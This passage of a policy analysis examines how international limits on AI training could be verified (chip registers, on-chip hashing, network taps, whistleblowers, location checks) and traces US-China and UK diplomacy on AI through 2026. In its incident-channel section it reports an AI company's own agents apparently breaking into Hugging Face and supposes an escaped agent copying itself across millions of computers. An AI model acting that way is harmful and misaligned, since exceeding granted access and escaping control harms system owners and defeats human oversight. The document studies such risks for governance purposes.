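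Comparing Chinese companies would help separate these causes. ByteDance says it has stopped distilling other companies' models but still runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. If it keeps pace while companies that lost both chips and distillation fall behind, chips probably matter more than distillation. Researchers would also need private benchmarks, better figures for China's total compute, and the dates when American developers finished their unreleased models. Embedded evaluators could supply those dates.

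None of this would directly test how China responds when the United States slows down. Anthropic's delay of its next generation of models is too short to have a detectable effect on the gap between the two countries, which has ranged from 4 to 14 months. If every leading American developer worked at half speed for six months, the effect would probably be measurable, but governments want to know how China would respond before they agree to such a slowdown.

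## Whether compliance with an agreement can be checked

Governments would be more willing to slow down together if each could check that the others were complying. In 2023 Hinton doubted that such checks were possible. Researchers have since worked out in some detail how inspectors could look for secret AI projects. A project as large as today's biggest training runs would be difficult to hide, but a much smaller one would be easy, so how well compliance can be checked depends heavily on where an agreement sets its limits.

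### Why inspectors would count chips

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms, which can be copied onto a hard drive, because chips are physical objects with serial numbers and a large training run takes thousands of them. Few companies can make them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) put the number of factories able to produce suitable chips at fewer than two dozen. Large numbers of chips also use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Electricity use alone is weaker evidence, because aluminium smelters also use a lot.

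Some arithmetic shows how large a project inspectors would be looking for. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

An H100 costs about $30,000 and draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling.

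| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | $9.6 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $960 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $96 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 450 kilowatts | $9.6 million |

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about as much electricity as 37,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, uses about as much as two large supermarkets, and the chips would fit in about ten cabinets in a basement. A violator who spread the run over a year would need only a quarter as many chips.

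Low limits also require a far more accurate inventory of chips. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors could account for 99.9 percent of 2 million chips, the missing 2,000 could complete six training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, but only a sixteenth of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Inspectors have to find hidden chips and also check how owners use the chips they have declared, because counting chips does not show what they are used for. A company with 500,000 H100s in a known data centre could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than six days, and the building would look no different from outside.

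### Shavit's scheme

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed checks at three points: on the chip, in the data centre and along the supply chain.

The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would interrupt the work at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy the part of the model's weights that was in the chip's memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the firmware would record only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the copy. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The moments have to be random, because otherwise the owner could load harmless weights just before each copy.

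In the data centre, the owner would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and the full weights at regular intervals. Because training is almost repeatable, an inspector can start from one saved set of weights, rerun a short stretch, and check whether the result is close to the next saved set. The inspector can check a few stretches at random instead of repeating the whole run. If the transcript also leads to weights that match the hash on the chip, it is probably genuine, and the inspector can use it to learn how much compute and what data the run used.

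Governments would register each chip when it left the factory and each time it changed hands. Inspectors would then visit chips chosen at random, check their serial numbers and hashes, and look for signs of tampering. An owner who did not want foreigners in the building could send the server to a neutral site.

Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. If a share q of the world's chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that s random inspections would miss all of them is (1 − q)ˢ. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors need:

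s ≈ 2.3 / q

Suppose there are 10 million chips. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 0.32 percent of them, so inspecting 720 chips every three months is enough. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors need to check 72,000. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP takes three inspectors, and enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290.

Shavit assumes, more cautiously, that someone breaking the agreement has chips three times as fast as the H100 and uses them at full capacity, and so needs far fewer of them. He estimates that catching training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. On the same assumptions, enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300. The number of inspectors needed also rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

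The scheme has several gaps, most of which Shavit points out. Researchers have fooled the existing methods for checking transcripts, and a government might be willing to use more compute to forge one than it used for the forbidden run. Hundreds of thousands of chips in use in 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and manufacturers have sold millions more since. Some owners use the same chips for weather forecasting and other scientific work, and inspectors would have to exempt them until they could reliably tell that work from AI training. The scheme is dependable only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a hash recorded before a run passed the limit doesn't show that the run broke it.

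### Six layers of verification

Shavit relies heavily on the chips themselves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, look for ways to catch a determined government even if one method fails. They divide the problem into four questions. Did developers use their declared chips as they say they did? Did that use follow the rules? Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs? And does anyone have a large number of undeclared chips? Inspectors need to answer all four well, because a cheat will exploit whichever one they are worst at answering.

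They describe six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of what it runs | Features in recent chips from Nvidia, Huawei and others | Features that a hostile government cannot break, perhaps in new chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, for comparison with the owner's account | Designs | Suitable taps and a reliable way to interpret the data |
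| Power and other sensors | Sensors show how hard chips are working, while trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Power meters and early methods for rerunning training | Tamper-proof equipment and defences against forged records |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially and regularly meet inspectors | Similar programmes in other fields | Evidence that people would speak up under a government that punishes informers |
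| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about a narrow list of subjects | Long practice in other inspections | A dependable way to recognise lies |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies that already do this | Evidence that other countries can check |

The layers are more useful together. If six fully independent layers each had a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, together they would have a 95 percent chance. In practice they are not fully independent, since a weakness in the trusted computers, for example, could affect both the taps and the sensors. But some layers also protect others. A government that wanted to tamper with its chips would have to involve engineers, and any of them might tell an inspector.

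Baker and colleagues treat visits to suspected sites, satellite images, cameras and financial audits as supplements, because a government could hide a data centre underground, underwater or inside an ordinary factory. These methods still make cheating harder. Few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, for example, so rival governments' spies would know which companies to watch.

The human layers could start soonest, because they need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance of at least one report. But if a government chose 30 people it trusted and watched them closely, it could cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent and the chance of any report to 3 percent. Such small teams will become more practical as AI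 takes over engineers' work. Baker and colleagues reply that data centres would still need builders and maintenance staff, though these people may not know what the chips are for.

### What works today, and how long the rest would take

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that countries could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a joint AI project. Countries could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but the researchers think this could change within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Even after the five years of work that their summary assumes, detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to check.

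Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think minimal versions of many checks could be ready in months, and sturdier ones in a few years, if a national government made them a priority. Baker and colleagues give no date for the whole system. They expect cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

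No government has made the effort that these estimates assume. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems had received little or no attention by early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one promising family of monitoring devices, less than half of one percent of the price of the chips for a 10²⁶ run. Many measures have nonetheless been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred.

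The best demonstration so far involved Britain's AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that they showed several organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on one another's private data without seeing the data. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data encrypted so that only an approved program can read it. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method widely now. But all the participants wanted the demonstration to work, whereas a government hiding a training run would try to defeat the method.

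*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a network tap, a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster in a way that both sides could trust. The design does not address hidden clusters. In November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western scholars compared ways for their governments to check each other's AI commitments. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before both governments could accept them.

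### Export controls as a trial

American export controls are a practical test of whether anyone can keep track of chips, and so far the results are poor. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes smuggling on a scale that undermines the controls. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The case was still open in November 2026, when Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring foreign data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify who is using their chips.

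*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends developing better checks for this purpose and later using them for international agreements. One would locate a chip by how quickly it answers a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres from it. A chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, because its reply to a server there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, unless someone steals the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

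Congress may soon require location tracking for advanced chips that leave the United States. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that in 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which contains this requirement. Senators added a version to their annual defence bill. The tracking would help an American regulator follow American chips, but an international agreement would also need to cover the chips that Huawei makes in China and those inside the United States, which China would want to count.

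Governments could also require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report on their customers, much as banks report suspicious payments. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a company or army that owns its chips does not go through a cloud provider, so nobody outside would report on it.

### Better algorithms, scattered chips and longer reasoning

As algorithms improve, a party that breaks the agreement needs fewer chips to train an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now, and the violator would need about 1,200 H100s instead of 32,000. After a little over four years, 320 would be enough.

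An agreement could lower its limit each year to keep up, but the limit would soon be so low that inspectors could hardly police it. It could also restrict research on algorithms, as the draft treaty does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such a restriction, and warns that publishing the methods could help people evade them. Large experiments need many chips and would be easier to find than a few people with a new idea. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting those experiments and chip production if governments need more time. They do not think anyone can permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They think inspectors should watch the frontier so that countries can prepare defences before everyone else catches up.

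A cheat could also divide a large training run among many sites. If the 32,000 chips for a 10²⁶ run were spread across 100 buildings, each building would need as much power as two supermarkets. Chips in a training run constantly exchange data, so spreading them out used to slow training a lot, but researchers keep finding ways to reduce the exchange. Harack and colleagues assume that scattered training will eventually work almost as well as training in one place, and think governments could still verify an agreement. The main remedy is to track chips instead of buildings, because a register would show that 32,000 chips were missing wherever they were. A hundred sites also need more staff, any of whom might reveal the violation.

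Tracking would not detect a network of ordinary gaming computers, because no proposed register covers them. Such networks are inefficient, and Baker and colleagues expect that whistleblower programmes and spies would have a good chance of finding a large one because so many people would be involved.

Limits on training also miss what a model can do by reasoning for longer when it answers. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter. Suppose someone runs a model with 100 billion active parameters on 320 H100s, and each chip achieves only a tenth of the speed assumed above:

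320 × 4 × 10¹³ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 64,000 tokens a second

A cluster that would need three months to train a model at the draft treaty's limit could run almost 1,300 agents at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. If its owner already had a capable model, the cluster could run these agents as a large team of AI researchers or hackers from its first day.

Baker and colleagues propose checking every large use of compute, including running finished models. Shavit suggests that chips running a model could also record hashes, which inspectors would compare with a list of declared models. Power use can help to roughly distinguish training from other work. These methods would not reliably detect 320 chips, because Baker and colleagues designed their layers of verification for thousands of chips working for months. Governments would have to rely more on preventing theft of the weights, and they could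 do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Keeping secrets during inspections

An inspector with full access could steal a model worth billions or learn how an army uses AI. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between openness and security the central political difficulty for some agreements. A government might reject inspections for this reason even if it were complying with the agreement.

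The proposed solution is to have computers, rather than inspectors, examine the secret files. When a developer trains a model, the developer's chips would send the inspectors hashes of the data and weights. Later, the developer would take the original files to a neutral data centre, guarded by both governments and disconnected from outside networks. The hashes would prove that these were the same files. An agreed program would then check them against the rules and report only whether they passed.

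A pass-or-fail answer contains one bit of information, so a thousand tests would leak at most a thousand bits, while the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 16 trillion bits. Inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass.

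Each government would still worry that the other had built a hidden weakness into the equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and guard the computers in such a centre, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the room and blocks any radio signals. Taps and sensors in ordinary data centres would need simple, public designs, and both sides would need to be able to take the devices apart.

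Confidential computing needs no neutral data centre but offers less protection. Harack thinks it is good enough for most commercial models but would not rely on it against the hackers of the United States or China. Intel counted 55 security flaws in 2024 in its own and a competitor's confidential computing technologies. If inspectors had to rely on chips and found a flaw that software could not fix, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Devices that owners can attach to existing chips are therefore more realistic.

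Countries would have to disclose some information, including where their large data centres are. An enemy could use this information to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

### How much certainty was enough for nuclear weapons

Nuclear inspections have always left some chance that a violation goes undetected. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, in time for other countries to respond. For the most sensitive material, it has traditionally aimed for a 90 percent chance of detection within about a month. Shavit uses the same figure in his calculations, and Baker and colleagues mention it as a level a government might accept.

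The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, when its inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear sites while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb in places they were not inspecting. The agency later gained wider rights to visit undeclared sites and take samples. AI inspectors could miss undeclared data centres in the same way if they watched the declared ones closely but had no reliable register of chips.

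American officials applied a looser standard to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, wanted to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the Soviet Union its benefit. A few hidden missiles would not have been militarily significant, because each side had thousands of other nuclear weapons.

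By Nitze's standard, how reliably an AI agreement's inspectors must detect violations depends on its purpose. If countries agree to test models above 10²⁶ FLOP before release, a country that secretly trains one slightly larger model gains little, so the agreement can still work if inspectors miss some violations. If they agree to prevent superintelligence, one secret project that succeeds could be decisive. A 90 percent chance of detection may then be too low, although it could still deter a government that feared getting caught.

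Inspectors also have to detect a violation in time. They can remove plutonium after finding it, but once a model exists, its owner can hide copies anywhere. Shavit's scheme would normally find a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. Inspectors could catch it earlier by looking for runs at half the limit, which would take about twice as many inspections.

Other countries would have less time to respond to a violation as a pause went on. Today a secret cluster of 3,200 H100s would need about 900 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improved ninefold over two years, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 100 days. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) similarly concludes that a cheat can reach the frozen frontier sooner as the supply of compute grows.

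Nuclear negotiators often set limits according to what they could detect, as in the 1963 test ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure an explosion. An AI agreement could start with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP or higher. At that scale, intelligence agencies have a reasonable chance of finding a large undeclared site, and whistleblowers and resident inspectors could watch the declared ones. Governments could then lower the limit as better monitoring devices became available. But they could not wait 16 years for those devices, because at the present rate of improvement a cheat would need only a few hundred chips after four years.

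## Whether rival governments will agree

Inspectors are useful only once governments have agreed on what to inspect. The United States and China have both accepted several international texts on AI since the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, but none of them limits which AI models either country may train.

### Summits and treaties since Bletchley

| Text | What it commits governments to | Who stayed out |
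|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Working on shared thresholds for severe risks; not binding | China |
| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI; binding on countries that ratify it | China and Russia, which had no part in the negotiations |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | General principles on open, inclusive and sustainable AI; not binding | The United States and Britain |
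| UN resolution on a Global Dialogue, August 2025 | A yearly meeting | Nobody formally, though the US government rejects a UN role in governing AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation, mainly on access to AI and skills | No leading AI power |

The Seoul ministers came closest to setting a limit. They agreed to work out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Their examples included a model that helps terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. China joined the discussions but did not sign. France then widened the next summit, in Paris, to include jobs, energy use and AI for public services, and the summit's statement contained no thresholds.

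Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said it was too vague about how global governance would work and did not deal properly with national security. Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. China signed, as did about 60 other governments and organisations.

A year later, India got the United States, Britain and China to sign the same declaration, along with more than 80 others. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign because the declaration doesn't govern anything and requires very little of its signatories.

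The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. Countries that join the treaty must assess AI's risks to human rights, give people ways to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether to ban particular uses. But the treaty exempts national defence, lets countries exempt national security work, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use. Each country also chooses how to apply it to private companies. A developer could therefore race to build a superintelligence without its government breaking the treaty. The Biden administration signed it, but US ratification would probably require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

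The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state, which gives countries without frontier developers a voice. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The dialogue covers only civilian AI, and it cannot impose limits because it ends with a summary by its chairs.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at an estate near San Francisco to start official talks on AI, InfoCom reported. Officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), both sides described their views of the risks, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Tarun Chhabra, one of the three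 co-chairs, later presented Anthropic's case for chip controls to the Senate. There was no second session while Biden was president.

Biden and Xi reached one understanding on AI when they affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, but it has no legal force and neither government can inspect the other's command system. Human control was already American policy, and neither leader had an obvious reason to want a machine to make that decision. The understanding shows that the two countries can agree on a prohibition when obeying it requires them to give up almost nothing.

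AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led for the American side, said he doubted there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each government could therefore tell its public that the other had come to the talks from weakness. This makes talks easier to start, although any concessions become harder to defend.

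Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and their governments then published separate accounts.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet saying that the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry also announced the dialogue, a round in November and an incident channel. The two accounts match in substance but differ on Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House said both sides would use it, while the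 Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

Neither account describes a limit on AI or a requirement to report any particular incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The dialogue was also meant to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems", though he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods would go further than anything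 in the September accounts, because each government could see how carefully the other examines its models.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

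Taken literally, this covers every military decision, which goes much further than the 2024 understanding on the use of nuclear weapons. But both countries' warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The leaders presumably did not mean to ban these guns, so they must have had a narrower class of decisions in mind, and without a text nobody can say which. Even if an officer must approve a machine's recommendation, he has little control over the decision if he approves it in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

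It is not clear whether officials held the AI dialogue session that both governments had promised for November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue. VOA's report on the meeting describes the leaders' understanding but mentions no separate session, though one may still have taken place. The China-US "Political Dialogue" in Beijing on 12 November was a different event. UA.News' *China and US hold political dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026) describes party officials, business figures and think tanks discussing US-China relations in general.

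Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also said the technology needed watching.

### What an incident channel needs

The channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff to do it.

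The US government can warn other governments only about incidents it knows of, and no general federal law requires American developers to report them. California's 15-day reporting deadline may also be too long for the US to warn China in time. If an escaped agent copied itself and doubled the number of computers it controlled every day, starting with 100, it would control 800 after three days and about 3.3 million after 15.

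The company may not know either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the attack began on 11 July, and the company found out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. No legal deadline would have made it report before then, so a channel also depends on companies monitoring their own models well.

The experts VOA interviewed disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but could overwhelm the staff with minor reports, and each report would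 give a rival information about weaknesses in American or Chinese systems. The breach of the Australian health portal shows another gap, since a channel between two countries doesn't require either of them to warn a third.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. This offers a model of a clear threshold, because nuclear detonations are rare and easy to recognise. Governments would need a more detailed list of criteria for AI, perhaps based on how many computers an agent has reached, whether these include hospital, power grid or military systems, and whether the agent is still running.

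Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that ordered an attack will not report it. But a government told of an accident has to decide whether to believe it, since a real attacker could also claim that an attack was an accident. Technical staff who already know each other's methods could send evidence, such as records of what the agent did, fast enough to help. Sisson says that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should be told quickly.

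The two countries are not equally prepared to staff such a channel. The American institute that tests models has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of the budget of the British one, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. China has no single equivalent and has presented a network of universities and institutes as its counterpart.

A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI talks are now part of wider negotiations that include a tariff truce, which the two governments extended by only two months beyond 10 November. A dispute over trade or Taiwan could close the channel just when tension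 makes a misunderstanding more dangerous, unless both sides agree to keep it open whatever else happens.

### What China wants

Chinese officials say they want AI to stay under human control, but they have not proposed slowing its development. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi said in Washington that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to ensure human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented in October 2023, calls for testing based on a system's risk. It also says every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies or unilateral sanctions to hold others back.

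That position would conflict with Amodei's plan, which uses chip controls to protect the American lead so that the United States can slow down. To Beijing, the plan looks like a request to accept second place permanently in the name of safety. Even an equal freeze would favor the leading country, because it would preserve the existing gap. China could gain from a freeze if it feared an American superintelligence more than it resented the gap, but its officials have not publicly said that it does.

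Trump has described China's position in two incompatible ways, and official Chinese statements match neither. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. After it, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop America's progress because America was far ahead.

China wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that position on 28 September, though he also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer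 ones, Asia Times reports. These proposals are mainly about sharing technology and giving developing countries a say, but they would also win China customers and votes.

The disagreement over where to negotiate is serious because the United States can be outvoted at the UN, while in direct talks China has to face American chip controls alone. Yet each country has supported a nonbinding UN resolution on AI proposed by the other. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI in July.

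Bessent's list of possible topics suggests where the United States and China might agree on more. Yeni Şafak reports that it includes AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, both of which could harm either government. Limits on training are harder to agree on because China would almost certainly ask for chips in return. Giving up a few months of the American lead could be reasonable in exchange for a limit that inspectors could check, but the Trump administration has sold China chips without asking for such a limit.

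### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, and its members account for 85 percent of the world's economic output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*.

Burnham had told the UN in September that he would seek a single set of global principles and standards, as diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reports. He made the plan more urgent on 30 November, when his office published the letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warning that AI could outrun human control. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the letter also warned that signs of AI improving itself without people might appear only after the process had begun. If so, governments that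 wait for proof will be too late to prevent it. But acting before there is proof may mean acting on a false alarm, and AISI stressed how uncertain it was.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents.
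3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

The second and third are close to what Amodei and the September paper recommend, and to existing laws in California and Europe. They would also provide information to report through the American-Chinese incident channel. The fourth is an aim that nearly any government could say it already meets.

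The first guardrail could be extremely strict or have no effect, depending on what developers must do to comply. They might have to prove, before training a much more capable system, that people could control it. AISI's doubts about present safety techniques suggest that this requirement would in effect halt such training until the science improved. The rule would change nothing if developers only had to state that people remained in charge. Burnham has not said which he means, and his four points include no limit on computing power or on the pace of development.

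AISI is supposed to make the plan more precise by publishing proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. A useful standard would specify a test, who runs it and what result counts as passing. The G20 meeting is a difficult place to start, because Trump is hosting it and has just rejected global regulation while in Shenzhen.

The leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that Burnham admits the world cannot wait that long. If the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about fivefold in the year between AISI's letter and the summit.

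The G20 has successfully coordinated financial regulation. After the 2008 crisis, its leaders created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 and endorsed stricter capital rules for banks in 2010. Experts wrote the standards, national regulators put them into law, and other members reviewed the results, all without a treaty. AISI's standards could work the same way, without a new international authority. But the United States wanted the financial reforms, and they came after a crisis that had already cost every member a great deal.

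In 2019 the G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed principles for human-centred, transparent and accountable AI, but these did not stop the race. The G20 usually works by consensus, although in 2025 the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit. They could do the same at the Manchester summit, but a compact without the United States would leave out most frontier developers. Asked whether Britain could get Washington and Beijing to agree on supervising AI, Burnham said it "feels challenging" (Hornung, *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*).

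Britain's case is weaker because it cannot itself compel the independent checks it is asking other countries to guarantee. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cites reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI. Stuart Harvey, who runs a British data company, told ITPro that the government should consider making openness a condition of operating in Britain. That would lose Britain some goodwill among developers, but the government could impose the condition before the summit and without anyone's agreement.

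The companies have meanwhile signed an easier agreement, a set of ten principles published on 4 December at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles hosted Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that they call for AI to be safe and honest by design and for people always to be in control. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that helped to draft the principles, says they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

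### Do small steps lead to limits?

Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement between Washington and Beijing could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees some value in dialogue for building confidence.

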